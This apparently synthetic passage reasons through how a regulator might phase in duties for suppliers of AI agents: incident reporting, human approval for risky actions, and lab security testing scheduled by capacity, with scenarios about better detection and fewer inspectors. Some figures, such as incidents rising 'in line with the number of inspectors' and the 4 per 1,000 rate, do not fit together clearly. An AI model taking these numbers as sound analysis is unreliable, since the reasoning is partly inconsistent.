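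The regulator should then consider each duty separately. Suppliers can report incidents without further help, so that duty should start immediately. They can also add human approval for risky actions without waiting for the regulator, although they may need 60 days to change their products.

The security test depends on a laboratory that has just opened and can test ten agents a month, so testing all 60 agents on the market will take until the end of month 14. The regulator should begin with the 20 most widely used, which account for 80 percent of customers, and apply the duty to each agent once the laboratory has tested it. Most customers would then be using tested agents by the end of month 10, six months earlier than planned. Some agents will fail, and their customers may have to do without them while the suppliers fix the faults. The regulator should warn those customers in advance.

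A better detection method could change this decision. Suppose the regulator started using a new tool in month 8, applied it to records from the start of the delay and found that the true rate had been 4 per 1,000 all along. Incidents would then have risen from 4 a month to 12, in line with the number of inspectors. This would weaken the case for hurrying the security tests, but the first two duties should still start early because suppliers no longer need the extra time.

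The decision would be harder if the hazard had risen but the regulator's capacity had not. With only four inspectors and no laboratory, the regulator could not run the security test, and each inspector would have to handle three incidents a month. It should still start the reporting and approval duties, and it should stop suppliers from signing up new customers for the most powerful agents until a laboratory can test those agents.
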